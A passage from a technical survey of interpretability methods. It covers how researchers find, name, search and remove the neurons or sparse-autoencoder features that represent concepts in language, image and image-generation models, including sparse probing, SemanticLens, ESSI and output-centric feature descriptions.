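Here $z_n$ is the list of activations on example $n$, and $y_n$ is 1 if the example contains the concept and -1 if it doesn't. The first term is zero for an example that lies clearly on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the example moves towards the wrong side. The weights $c_n$ stop the larger class from dominating. The second term penalizes large coefficients, and the constraint allows at most $k$ nonzero coefficients.

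The algorithm alternates between two steps. The first trains an ordinary classifier on a fixed set of $k$ units, which is easy, and its solution also gives a lower bound on the loss for every other set. In the second step, another solver proposes the set with the lowest loss that the bounds so far allow. When the best loss found equals that lowest allowed loss, no better set exists.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because Gurnee and colleagues gave the exact method only the 50 units with the largest mean differences and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger $k$. Even 50 units contain about 537 million sets of eight. The table shows the average F1 on new data, using the best layer for each model and concept.

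| How the units were chosen | One unit | Eight units | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many units | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact optimisation | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mean difference does as well as any other method for a single unit and is about one or two points behind the best for eight. However, the methods that need more compute were tested only on units that had already passed a filter based on mean difference (the top 1,024 per layer, or the top 50 for the exact method). That filter might have removed a unit like unit 3 in the example, so a wider search may gain more than the table shows. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the fast ranking to find promising units and the exact method to refine the choice.

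Precision and recall help to interpret an imperfect match between a neuron and a concept. The probe for passive verbs selected a neuron with high recall and low precision, which was active on all the passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. The probe for verbs in general selected a neuron with high precision and low recall, which wasn't active on passive verbs. Both neurons seem to follow grammatical categories that differ slightly from the textbook ones.

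Sparse probes can miss relevant units. If two units carry the same information, the second adds nothing to the classifier, so the probe leaves it out. An engineer who then switches off the chosen unit leaves its duplicate active. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the units already found and probing again.

The model may also barely rely on units that classify a concept well. Gurnee and colleagues switched off one French neuron in their smallest model, and its prediction loss on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, switching off one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Switching off individual neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The model may have computed these facts earlier, or other neurons may also have carried them.

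### Choosing units by switching them off

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, use a unit's effect on the output as a criterion for selecting it. Their method works on the language model GPT-2 large and has three steps.

1. The model reads $m$ examples of the concept. Averaging its last-layer vectors over all the words in each example, and then over the examples, gives one concept vector.
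2. The concept vector goes into the model as though it were the embedding of a single word.
3. The researchers choose a set $T$ of words associated with the concept. They switch off neuron $j$ in layer $l$ and convert that layer's output directly into word probabilities, skipping the layers above. The neuron's score is the total change in the log-probabilities of the chosen words:

$$E_{l,j}=\sum_{t\in T}\big|\log p_{\text{off}}(t)-\log p_{\text{on}}(t)\big|.$$

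If switching off a neuron halves the probability of one word and leaves the others unchanged, the score is $\log 2\approx0.69$. Doubling the probability gives the same score, so neurons that suppress hateful words count as much as neurons that promote them.

Using a single concept vector instead of 2,000 separate examples cuts the number of runs needed to test GPT-2 large's neurons of this kind, of which there are about 184,000, from 369 million to 184,000. But an average of last-layer vectors may be unlike anything the first layer normally receives, and skipping the upper layers ignores what they would have done with the neuron's output.

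For hate speech, Kavuri and colleagues built the vector from 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments, without a contrasting group of harmless ones. They switched off the ten highest-scoring neurons and had the model predict the last token (a word or word fragment) of ten hateful sentences. The average probability of the correct token fell to 0.0000053. They take this as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech.

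A simpler explanation is that these neurons matter for predicting any text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing at random would give the correct token a probability of about 0.00002, nearly four times as high. A model that had lost only its hateful content should still do better than random guessing on the ordinary words and punctuation that end many sentences. Running the same test on harmless sentences would help settle this.

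Their experiment on gender is more convincing because it includes a contrast. To find "male" neurons, they subtracted the effect on words like "she" and "mother" from the effect on words like "he" and "father". They had the model predict the gender of people in short biographies. Turning off 11 male neurons lowered accuracy for men from 98.4% to 5.0% and raised accuracy for women from 95.1% to 99.2%. Turning off 11 female neurons lowered accuracy for women to 2.9%, while accuracy for men stayed above 96%. The rise for women is partly automatic, since the test only compares the probabilities of the two groups of words, but general damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such opposite results.

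### Finding features in image generators

The same problem arises with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it in one or more steps. Someone may want to stop such a model from drawing a certain object or style, and SAE features are natural units to switch off. Baker lists four earlier ways to get from a concept to features: adaptive thresholding, exact sparse probing, and two methods built for image generators, SAeUron and CASL.

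Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, compare a feature's share of all activation in the two groups. If $\mu_i(P)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on data with the concept, and $\mu_i(N)$ its average on data without it, the score is

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(P)}{\sum_j\mu_j(P)}-\frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j\mu_j(N)}.$$

A feature that accounts for 4% of the activation on dog images and 0.5% on other images scores 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035. Because the score compares shares, a general rise in activation doesn't raise every feature's score. Cywiński and Deja compute the scores separately at each denoising step, keep the highest-scoring features and multiply their activations by a negative number while the model generates an image.

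They needed about two features per object on average, and had to tune the number of features and the strength of the edit for each object. In a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, their method beat nine others at removing styles, with an average score of 97.9% for removing the target and preserving everything else. For objects it came second with 83.7%, behind 94.3% for a method that retrains part of the model. *SAEmnesia* (2025) argues that an SAE trained without labels may spread one concept over several features, so it uses labels when training the SAE.

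CASL, as Baker describes it, learns an edit for each concept by training a linear map from the SAE's features to a change in the layer's output. It uses CLIP to reward changes that make the image look more like the concept, then selects the feature that the map weights most heavily. Each training step runs the image generator and CLIP, so the method takes a lot of compute.

Baker's own method, ESSI, avoids generating images while it searches for features. It works as follows.

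1. The image generator SDXL-Turbo draws 25 images for each of 20 objects, and the program stores the SAE features for every patch of each image.
2. A segmentation model marks the patches that show the object.
3. The program ranks the features by SAeUron's score, but only over the marked patches, so the dog is compared with other objects and not with their backgrounds.
4. Using the ranked list, it looks for the smallest number of features that lets a classifier separate the marked patches from the rest of the same images. The classifier must reach 95% of the accuracy of one that uses every feature. A binary search finds the number, up to a maximum of 64, in about six trials.
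5. To set the strength of removal, it trains another classifier on the layer's raw activations. It then picks the weakest edit after which this classifier still detects the object in at most 5% of the patches where it did before. A similar procedure sets the strength for inserting an object.

Baker reimplemented the other methods on the same generator and the same SAEs. The removal score in the table is the average of two shares, the share of target images in which a classifier no longer recognises the object and the share of other images in which it still recognises the right object. A method that left every image unchanged would score about 0.5. The insertion score is the change in the classifier's score for the inserted object divided by the average change for the other 19 objects. For each task, the first column uses a strength chosen with a classifier on stored activations, as in step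 5, and the second uses a strength chosen by a search over generated images.

| Method | Trillions of operations to choose features | Removal, classifier | Removal, search | Insertion, classifier | Insertion, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 27.8 | 0.833 | 0.911 | 1.99 | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 27.8 | 0.830 | 0.845 | 2.48 | 2.52 |
| Exact sparse probing | 27.9 | 0.830 | 0.804 | 1.86 | 1.88 |
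| SAeUron | 250,000 | 0.850 | 0.960 | 2.59 | 2.48 |
| CASL | 56,300 | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

ESSI chooses its features with about 9,000 times fewer operations than SAeUron. The two sparse-probing methods need just as few, so the saving comes from training classifiers on stored activations instead of generating images for every candidate setting. The saving is smaller for ESSI's best results, because searching for the strength takes another 30,600 trillion operations. With that search included, ESSI uses about an eighth as many operations as SAeUron and reaches a removal score of 0.911, compared with SAeUron's 0.960.

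SAeUron probably stays ahead on removal because it tries several sets of features and keeps the one that removes the object best. The results for individual objects fit this. For "human", ESSI scored 0.51 with either strength, while SAeUron scored 0.91 and 0.87, so ESSI seems to have chosen the wrong features. For "birds", ESSI rose from 0.51 to almost 1 when the strength came from the search, so the features were right and the first edit was too weak.

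Baker used a single random seed, so small differences such as 0.833 against 0.830 mean little. CASL's result reflects the test conditions more than the method, since its developers had tested it on faces, with a different generator and 50 denoising steps.

### Searching the names that units already have

Once someone has named all the units, every later search for a concept takes almost no work. Ke and colleagues looked up units by name in their model of infant vision and used them to pick the picture of the right object out of four. This worked 77.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but the test covered only objects whose names had been assigned to units.

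Public tools offer the same kind of search. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with written descriptions, lets visitors search the descriptions. A search by meaning can match "dog" to a description that says "hound", but it can't find a dog feature whose description is wrong.

Each wrong name causes two errors in a search. CLIP-Dissect named one unit "zebra", but it is probably a stripe detector. A search for "stripes" will miss this unit, and a search for "zebra" will return it even though it may also respond to shirts and fences. Using photographs of striped and plain objects to rank units for stripes would probably have put it near the top, whatever its name.

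A search of unit names is more likely to miss a unit when a concept has more than one. Suppose a concept has two units, and the naming method is right for 60% of units. If the errors are independent, the search finds both units 36% of the time, only one 48% of the time and neither 16% of the time. Comparing the query with a vector for each unit would avoid the names, but requires a way to obtain those vectors. For a concept that matters, a search of names is best used to suggest units to test on labelled examples.

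### What the examples have in common

The need for labelled data used to be the main argument against starting from examples. For each of 21 compound terms, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 passages containing the term and up to 8,000 containing only one of its two words. They could automate much of this work by using text patterns for some concepts and public databases for others, and the same data can be reused for many models. In ESSI, one model generates the example images and another marks the object in them, so no human has to label anything. This works for objects that a segmentation model can outline, but it is harder to see how it would work for an artistic style, which covers the whole image.

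A more persistent problem is that the positive examples may share something besides the concept. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a unit that represents politicians. If the negative examples are random words, a unit for people in general will look like a politician unit, because few random words are names. Using the names of other people as negatives fixes this, but then a unit for politics in general will look like a politician unit, because the data doesn't include other political terms, such as the names of parties. When they probed for athletes in particular sports, several of the neurons they found responded to any word connected with the sport, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to represent Canada.

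High accuracy on held-out data does not rule this out, because the held-out data usually has the same gaps. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but fewer than half of the cases in which it was active were titles, and the rest were section headings. The randomly chosen negative examples included too few headings to affect the score.

The remedy is to choose negatives that differ from the positives only in the concept. ESSI's classifiers compare patches of the same image, which share a style and setting. That comparison alone would favour any feature that responds to foreground objects, so the earlier ranking against other objects is also necessary.

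In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as sentences beginning "The parents" and "The parent". They multiply the difference in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the choice between "are" and "is". A neuron therefore scores highly only if its activation differs between the sentences and it affects the choice of verb. About 200 neurons chosen this way were enough to reproduce the model's choice of verb almost perfectly when the researchers replaced all the other neurons' activations with their averages. Such pairs are easy to write for grammatical number but harder to write for hate speech, where changing one word may also change the topic, the tone and the likely author.

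## Placing units in the embedding space of an image-text model

SemanticLens (Dreyer et al., Nature Machine Intelligence, August 2025) gives each unit a vector in the embedding space of a model such as CLIP. A user can then embed a word or picture and look for the units whose vectors are closest to it. This search doesn't rely on unit names, which may be wrong, or require new labelled examples for every concept.

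The heavy computation happens once per model. *SemanticLens Documentation*, the software's guide, shows how to build a "concept database" for chosen layers in a few lines of code and search it with one more line for a list such as "cats" and "dogs". Each new query takes one pass through the text encoder and one cosine similarity per unit. Units from different layers or models can share a database because their vectors all lie in the same space.

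Dreyer and colleagues also argue that embeddings can separate concepts that look alike in activation records. A nose unit and an eye unit have almost the same activations over a set of portraits, because nearly every face has both. Cropping each portrait to the part that a unit responds to gives images of noses for one unit and eyes for the other. However, the method takes more computation than matching activations, and it assumes that a few examples define a unit's concept well.

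### From a unit to a vector

The method turns a unit into a vector in four steps.

1. The network processes a large set of images, and each unit keeps the images with its highest mean activation. Dreyer and colleagues used 30 images per unit for most of their work on ImageNet.
2. A program crops each image to the part that matters for the unit. It uses Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which traces an activation back through the network and gives every pixel a relevance score. The crop includes every pixel with more than 1% of the highest score.
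3. The image encoder of a CLIP-like model, usually Mobile-CLIP, embeds each crop.
4. The average of these embeddings is the unit's vector.

If $E_u$ is the set of crops for unit $u$ and $F$ is the image encoder, the unit embedding is

$$\vartheta_u=\frac{1}{|E_u|}\sum_{x\in E_u}F(x).$$

Averaging the crops' embeddings reduces the influence of backgrounds. If 30 crops of dogs have unrelated backgrounds, the background part of the average shrinks by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30), while the dog part stays. A background that all the crops share, such as grass, doesn't shrink. If a unit responds to both dogs and cars, the average may lie between the two.

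Label quality levelled off at about 20 examples for ResNets, but adding examples could make the labels worse for VGG networks, an older convolutional design. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the top images of VGG units have less in common, so each extra image adds more noise.

### Searching, labelling and comparing

A search starts with a probe vector $p$, the embedding of a text or an image. For text, Dreyer and colleagues embed several phrasings, such as "watermark", "a watermark" and "an image of a close up of watermark", and average them. The score of unit $u$ is

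$$a(u,p)=\cos(\vartheta_u,p)-\cos(\vartheta_u,p_0),$$

where $p_0$ is the "null" embedding, which comes from the same phrasings with the concept left out. They justify the subtraction as a way to remove the influence of irrelevant words in the template, such as "image". The search returns the unit with the highest score:

$$u^*=\arg\max_u a(u,p).$$

To label a unit, they compare it with every concept in a list $C$ and keep the best one if its score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

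$$c^*(u)=\arg\max_{c\in C}a(u,c)\quad\text{if}\quad \max_{c\in C}a(u,c)\ge\tau,\qquad\text{otherwise no label}.$$

Suppose unit A has a cosine of 0.27 with "watermark" and 0.25 with the null text, while unit B has 0.24 and 0.18. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.06, so although unit A has the higher cosine with "watermark", the search returns unit B. When labelling a unit, the null term is the same for every candidate label, so it affects whether the unit gets a label but not which label it gets.

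The threshold varied between experiments. In one, a label only had to score higher than the null text, and in others the score had to reach 0.01 or 0.025. Unit A would keep the label "watermark" under the first two rules but not at 0.025.

The same vectors can measure how much of model $M$'s content also appears in model $N$. For each unit of $M$, we find the most similar unit of $N$, and then average the similarities:

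$$S_{M\to N}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{u\in M}\max_{v\in N}\cos(\vartheta_u,\vartheta_v).$$

The result depends on the direction of the comparison. If $M$ has a dog unit and a wheel unit, and $N$ has only an identical dog unit, then $S_{N\to M}=1$. If the wheel unit has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with $N$'s dog unit, then $S_{M\to N}=(1+0.4)/2=0.7$.

Dreyer and colleagues used this method to compare image classifiers. ResNets of similar size had more similar units, and so did ResNet-50s trained for longer. Looking at individual units helped explain the differences. A ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training data) had a unit for mop-like textures, which it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. ResNet50v2, which has the same design but was trained for 600 epochs, had a unit for the Komondor alone.

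### Clarity and redundancy

The average of 30 embeddings is most useful when the 30 crops have something in common. Dreyer and colleagues measure this with *clarity*, the average cosine between pairs of crops. For $n$ crops with embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$,

$$\text{clarity}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos(v_i,v_j).$$

If all 30 crops show dogs and each pair has a cosine of 0.8, the clarity is 0.8. If 15 show dogs and 15 show cars, with cosines of 0.8 within each group and 0.4 between them, the clarity falls to about 0.59. A unit for an abstract concept can also have low clarity, because its examples may look very different from one another. A separate measure of polysemanticity therefore splits the crops into two clusters, sums the embeddings in each, and subtracts the cosine of the two sums from 1.

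*Redundancy* measures how closely each unit resembles its nearest neighbour among the $m$ units under study:

$$\text{redundancy}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{u}\max_{v\ne u}\cos(\vartheta_u,\vartheta_v).$$

A model may still need many of its units when redundancy is high. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped fish are similar in meaning, but a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use the two kinds of stripes very differently.

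In studies with paid online participants, people's judgements of similarity, clarity and polysemanticity correlated with the computed measures at above 0.74. In one task, participants saw three groups of images, two from the same unit and one from another, and picked the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, while choosing by the embeddings gave the right answer over 97% of the time. The researchers excluded 49 of the 108 sets of answers for this task, mainly to remove people who were guessing, which probably strengthened the correlations.

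These measures can also guide training. When Dreyer and colleagues penalised large activations while training a ResNet-34 on a small part of ImageNet, the model's clarity rose from 45.0% to 60.2% and its redundancy fell from 84.4% to 44.8%. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) examined 17,455 SAE features of a CLIP model and found that most had low clarity. Features with stronger activations were usually clearer (correlation 0.75), so a single vector probably describes the weaker features least well.

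### What the searches found in an image classifier

Dreyer and colleagues used this method on ResNet50v2 in the searches for "person" and "watermark" that found neurons for hijabs, dark skin and overlaid text. They also searched for "bioluminescence" and found neurons for it, which suggests that the network has learned a fairly specific concept. Their search for "Hamburg" found neurons for ships and harbours. Dreyer and colleagues present this as the representation of an entire city, but neurons for harbours in general would give the same result.

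Labelling the neurons gave a rough inventory of the network. In the last layer, which has 2,048 neurons, the most common labels were "dog" (146 neurons), "insect" (34), "food" (32) and "bird" (31). More than a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, which helps explain the high count for dogs.

The list of labels for the class "Ox" had about 55 entries, including body parts, types of fur, farm work and breeds. No neuron matched the breeds Angus or Hereford. The list had no label for Indian people, palm trees or watermarks, so the failure to label the neurons that responded to them is due as much to the list as to the neurons. These neurons also contributed to other classes, the one for Indian people to "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the one for palm trees to "thatch" and "swim trunk".

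The paper gives the number 179 both to the neuron for Indian people and to a neuron in the same layer labeled "long fur", which Dreyer and colleagues describe as responding to long-furred animals on green grass. One of the numbers may be a mistake. If both are right, this is a single neuron that responds to at least two things that accompany oxen, and a single label or vector hides one of them.

An even longer list of names still omits some concepts. *From What to How* applied the same labelling to SAE features of CLIP, using thousands of class names from a larger version of ImageNet. Many features with strong activations matched their labels poorly, including features for clip art, game renderings and US states.

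### Auditing the "Ox" class

An audit asks whether a classifier relies on the right things. The auditor writes a list of valid concepts $V$ and a list of spurious concepts $W$, and gives each unit two scores:

$$a_{\text{valid}}(u)=\max_{c\in V}a(u,c),\qquad a_{\text{spur}}(u)=\max_{c\in W}a(u,c).$$

A unit for curved horns should have a positive valid score and a negative spurious score. If both scores are negative, someone needs to look at the unit's images. CRP also estimates how much each unit contributes to the class, so the auditor can ignore units that contribute little.

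For "Ox", the list of valid concepts included "curved horns" and "wide muzzle", and the list of spurious concepts included "palm tree", "cart" and "Indian person". ResNet50v2 relied on neurons for all three of these spurious concepts as well as on neurons for valid ones. Its decision also depended largely on a few neurons. One neuron contributed up to 60.8% of the relevance for an image, whereas no neuron in a VGG-16 contributed more than 8.0%.

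Dreyer and colleagues then tested whether these spurious concepts affect the output. They used an image generator to make pictures of the concepts without an ox, and compared the network's "Ox" scores for these pictures with its scores for photographs of oxen. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 when the pictures contained an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart, but only one of these. It fell to 0.91 when they contained all three, which means the generated picture scored higher than the ox photograph in about 9% of pairs. "Ox" was among the network's top five classes for more than half of the pictures containing all three.

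The most informative result is the comparison with VGG-16, which had no important neurons for palm trees. Replacing a savanna background with palm trees affected ResNet50v2 much more than VGG-16, as the audit had predicted. The test relies on the generator leaving out the ox, which it may not always do when asked for a cart. The test also changes the picture rather than the neurons, so it shows that palm trees affect the network but not that these particular neurons are responsible.

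An audit of 26 other classes found that every class had at least one important neuron that matched no valid concept. For example, neurons for snow contributed to "shovel", and neurons for children to "screwdriver". The measured size of the problem depends partly on the auditor's lists of valid concepts, since a legitimate feature missing from a list will also fail to match.

### Removing units from a melanoma classifier

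Dreyer and colleagues tested a more practical use on a VGG-16 they had trained to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Ordinary CLIP models may handle dermatology poorly, so the team used one trained on images of skin lesions. Their labels followed the ABCDE rule doctors use for melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), and they added labels for known artefacts in the photographs.

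The search found neurons for medically relevant signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. It also found neurons for rulers, plasters and red skin. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers counted slightly towards melanoma.

The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. In the other, they retrained the network on cleaned data with artefacts pasted onto random images, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on images without artefacts. But when the researchers tinted the test images red, the network without the 40 neurons still lost more than 20% accuracy on images of other lesions. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the tint.

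So removing the neurons with the right labels did not remove the concept, probably because other neurons carried some of the same information. The tint may also have disturbed neurons that should be kept, because colour is part of the ABCDE rule. That would help explain why accuracy fell on other lesions, even though more red should have made "not melanoma" more likely.

Later work in *From What to How* tested a classifier built on a CLIP model for skin lesions. As expected, adding red colouring lowered its accuracy on melanoma, from 80.5% to 59.9%, and raised it on other lesions, from 68.1% to 82.8%. The researchers then trained a second classifier with random changes along the direction that represents redness. Added red lowered its accuracy on melanoma by about 5 points, compared with about 21 for the first classifier.

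### How faithful the labels are

To test the labels, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make 40 pictures of every candidate concept and measured each unit's average activation on them. If $\bar a_u(c)$ is the average for concept $c$, the score for giving unit $u$ the label $c$ is

$$\phi(u,c)=\frac{\bar a_u(c)-\min_t \bar a_u(t)}{\max_t \bar a_u(t)-\min_t \bar a_u(t)}.$$

Suppose a unit's average activation is 2 for "dog", 1.5 for "fur" and 0 for "wheel". The label "dog" scores 1, "fur" scores 0.75 and "wheel" scores 0.

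The test compared SemanticLens with CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which matches activations to human labels, on 200 neurons in the last layer of each of five classifiers. The concepts came from ImageNet's class names, from Broden, and from Paco, a dataset of objects and their parts. The table gives averages over the five classifiers.

| Method | Paco | Broden | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
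| INVERT | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| SemanticLens | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

SemanticLens was best on Paco, perhaps because cropping helps with small parts such as the handle of a mug. It did worst on VGG networks, where it often scored lower than both other methods. Putting the concept into a template such as "a photograph of a dog" raised the average score of SemanticLens from 0.497 to 0.542, while CLIP-Dissect gained very little.

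Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, found a similar order on newer sets of units. They scored each label by how strongly generated pictures of it activated the unit. With a fixed list of labels, SemanticLens scored below CLIP-Dissect on two ResNets and two SAEs. Their extension, which also uses similar images that barely activate the unit, scored higher than both.

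Representing each unit with a single vector therefore seems to make naming slightly less accurate. It is less clear whether it also makes search less accurate, because both tests hold the unit fixed and compare labels. A test of search would hold the concept fixed, generate pictures of it, and check whether the units the search returns respond more strongly than the rest. The evidence for search in the original work consists mostly of examples.

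### What an empty result means

*SemanticLens*, Fraunhofer HHI's web page for its method, gives an example of a question that search can answer: "Does the network know that a blue-whitish veil is associated with melanoma?" Search can find a unit for the veil, but to show that the network associates the veil with melanoma, we also need to know that the unit raises the melanoma score. Dreyer and colleagues therefore combine search with relevance scores.

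Showing that no unit represents a concept is harder than showing that one does. The search formula always returns the highest-scoring unit, so an empty result means either that the best score fell below a threshold or that a person looked at the top images and saw no match. It directly shows that the embedding model places no single unit's strongest examples near the query.

Dreyer and colleagues describe the missing ox breeds, Angus and Hereford, as gaps in the network's knowledge and suggest that more training data could help. But their procedure for the "Ox" class could miss a neuron that represents a breed. It discarded neurons that contributed little to the class and gave each remaining neuron only its best label, so a neuron that fitted "Hereford" almost as well as "Brown" would count only as "Brown". Mobile-CLIP may also represent Herefords poorly, or the probing images may include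 too few of them.

The network may be able to tell a Hereford from an Angus even if no neuron represents either breed. ImageNet has no separate classes for breeds of cattle, so training did little to encourage a neuron for each breed. The network could instead combine neurons for brown fur, black fur and white faces.

A search for features can miss many of the concepts that a model represents. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs when asked, but researchers who trained an SAE with 34 million features on one of its layers found features for only about 60% of them. Suppose a search misses 40% of the concepts that a model represents, and never finds one that it doesn't represent. If the model is initially as likely to represent a concept as not, finding nothing raises the probability that it doesn't from 50% to about 71%. That is some evidence, but not enough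 to certify, for example, that a model has no representation of a person's race.

A better test of whether ResNet50v2 can distinguish the two breeds is to collect labelled photographs of both and train a probe on all the neurons of a layer. If the probe works on new photographs, the layer contains the information needed to tell the breeds apart, whatever the search returned. If the probe fails on a layer where similar probes for other animals succeed, we have much stronger evidence that the network can't distinguish the two breeds.

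## Learning the placement from a model's inputs and outputs

The images that activate a unit most can show what makes it active, but not how the rest of the network uses the activation. A classifier could have a clear "palm tree" unit that has no effect on its output, or one that makes it less likely to predict a class. Some researchers therefore argue that a unit's meaning must also depend on the model's outputs. They have tried tracing a unit's effect on the output, and training an encoder to place units using both a model's inputs and its outputs.

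### Activation and effect

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, distinguish a unit's activation from its contribution, the amount it adds to or subtracts from an output. A simple estimate of the contribution is

$$\text{contribution}_j=h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_j$ is the unit's activation, $y$ is the score of a class, and the derivative is the rate at which $y$ changes as $h_j$ rises. Suppose one unit has an activation of 10 and a derivative of -0.2, while another has an activation of 1 and a derivative of 3. Their contributions are -2 and 3, so the more active unit counts against the class.

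Melander and colleagues used a less noisy version of this estimate on ResNet-50. At every layer they examined, a few channels accounted for a larger share of the total contribution than of the total activation. They then looked for groups of channels that work together, once using contributions and once using activations, and removed the channels most associated with each class. When they used the groups based on contributions, they had to remove fewer channels to make the network fail on a class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the class "black widow" and left other classes largely unaffected.

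Language models show a similar split. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) passed each SAE feature's direction directly to the model's output layer and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. A feature's *input score* is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. Its *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature raises the listed tokens in the model's predictions.

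A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately led the model to write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored highly on both measures. Early layers typically had high input scores, and late layers typically had high output scores.

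Arad and colleagues recommend discarding features with low output scores before steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, this raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. They report a two- to threefold gain, but they measure it against the lower scores AxBench's developers had reported (0.191 and 0.140), so it overstates the filter's effect. The new averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activations best track a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

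### Describing a unit by what it promotes

If what activates a unit can differ from what the unit does to the model's output, a description based only on activating inputs may mislead anyone who wants to control the model. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of describing a language model's units by their outputs.

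The first, VocabProj, needs only the model's weights. If $v$ is the unit's direction and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final layer's activations into a score for each token, it computes

$$W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before the output. Another language model reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a description. The second method, TokenChange, sets the unit to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. TokenChange measures an effect, whereas VocabProj ignores everything that later layers do with the unit's output.

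The researchers compared these methods with MaxAct, the standard approach, which describes the texts that activate a unit most. In the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated texts while amplifying the unit and, separately, two random units. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

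For SAE features on the main activations of Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. On the input test, MaxAct beat a combination of the other two by only 3.5 points. Giving the describing model both kinds of evidence worked best, scoring about 67% on the input test and also improving results on the output test. The pattern held for other models and types of unit. The input test is lenient, however, because any difference in the averages counts.

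The two descriptions often complement each other. One unit was active mainly on text about business competition and promoted words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither description would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features, covered different aspects of one meaning for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input description.

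Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate seemingly inactive units. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features that had never been active on a large dataset and built prompts from the tokens those features promote or suppress. This activated 62% of the features from the model's main activations, but only 9.1% of those from its MLP layers (the layers of neurons between attention layers). Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one token, so these features may still rarely be active on ordinary text. The methods also depend on the model's vocabulary, and the researchers expect the methods to struggle with units that have no natural expression in words, such as those that track a token's position.

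### Second-order effects in CLIP

Describing a neuron by its effect on the model's output is especially convenient for images in CLIP, because the output is already a vector in a space shared with text. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) gives each neuron in the image encoder a vector in this space based on its effect on that output.

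Their version of the encoder is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and keeps a running vector for each patch and for an extra "class token". Each layer adds to these vectors, and at the end a matrix $P$ turns the class token's vector into the image embedding. A neuron in an MLP layer writes to one patch at a time. Attention heads in later layers then carry information from the patches to the class token.

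A neuron can therefore reach the output by several routes. Its direct effect, with no later layer in between, is nearly constant across images and says little. Its total effect is hard to measure by switching the neuron off, because later layers partly compensate. Gandelsman and colleagues instead compute the *second-order effect*, which travels from the neuron through one later attention head and then straight to the output. For neuron $n$ and image $I$ it is

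$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\big(p_i(I)\,\alpha_{h,i}(I)\big)\,\big(P\,V_h\,w_n\big).$$

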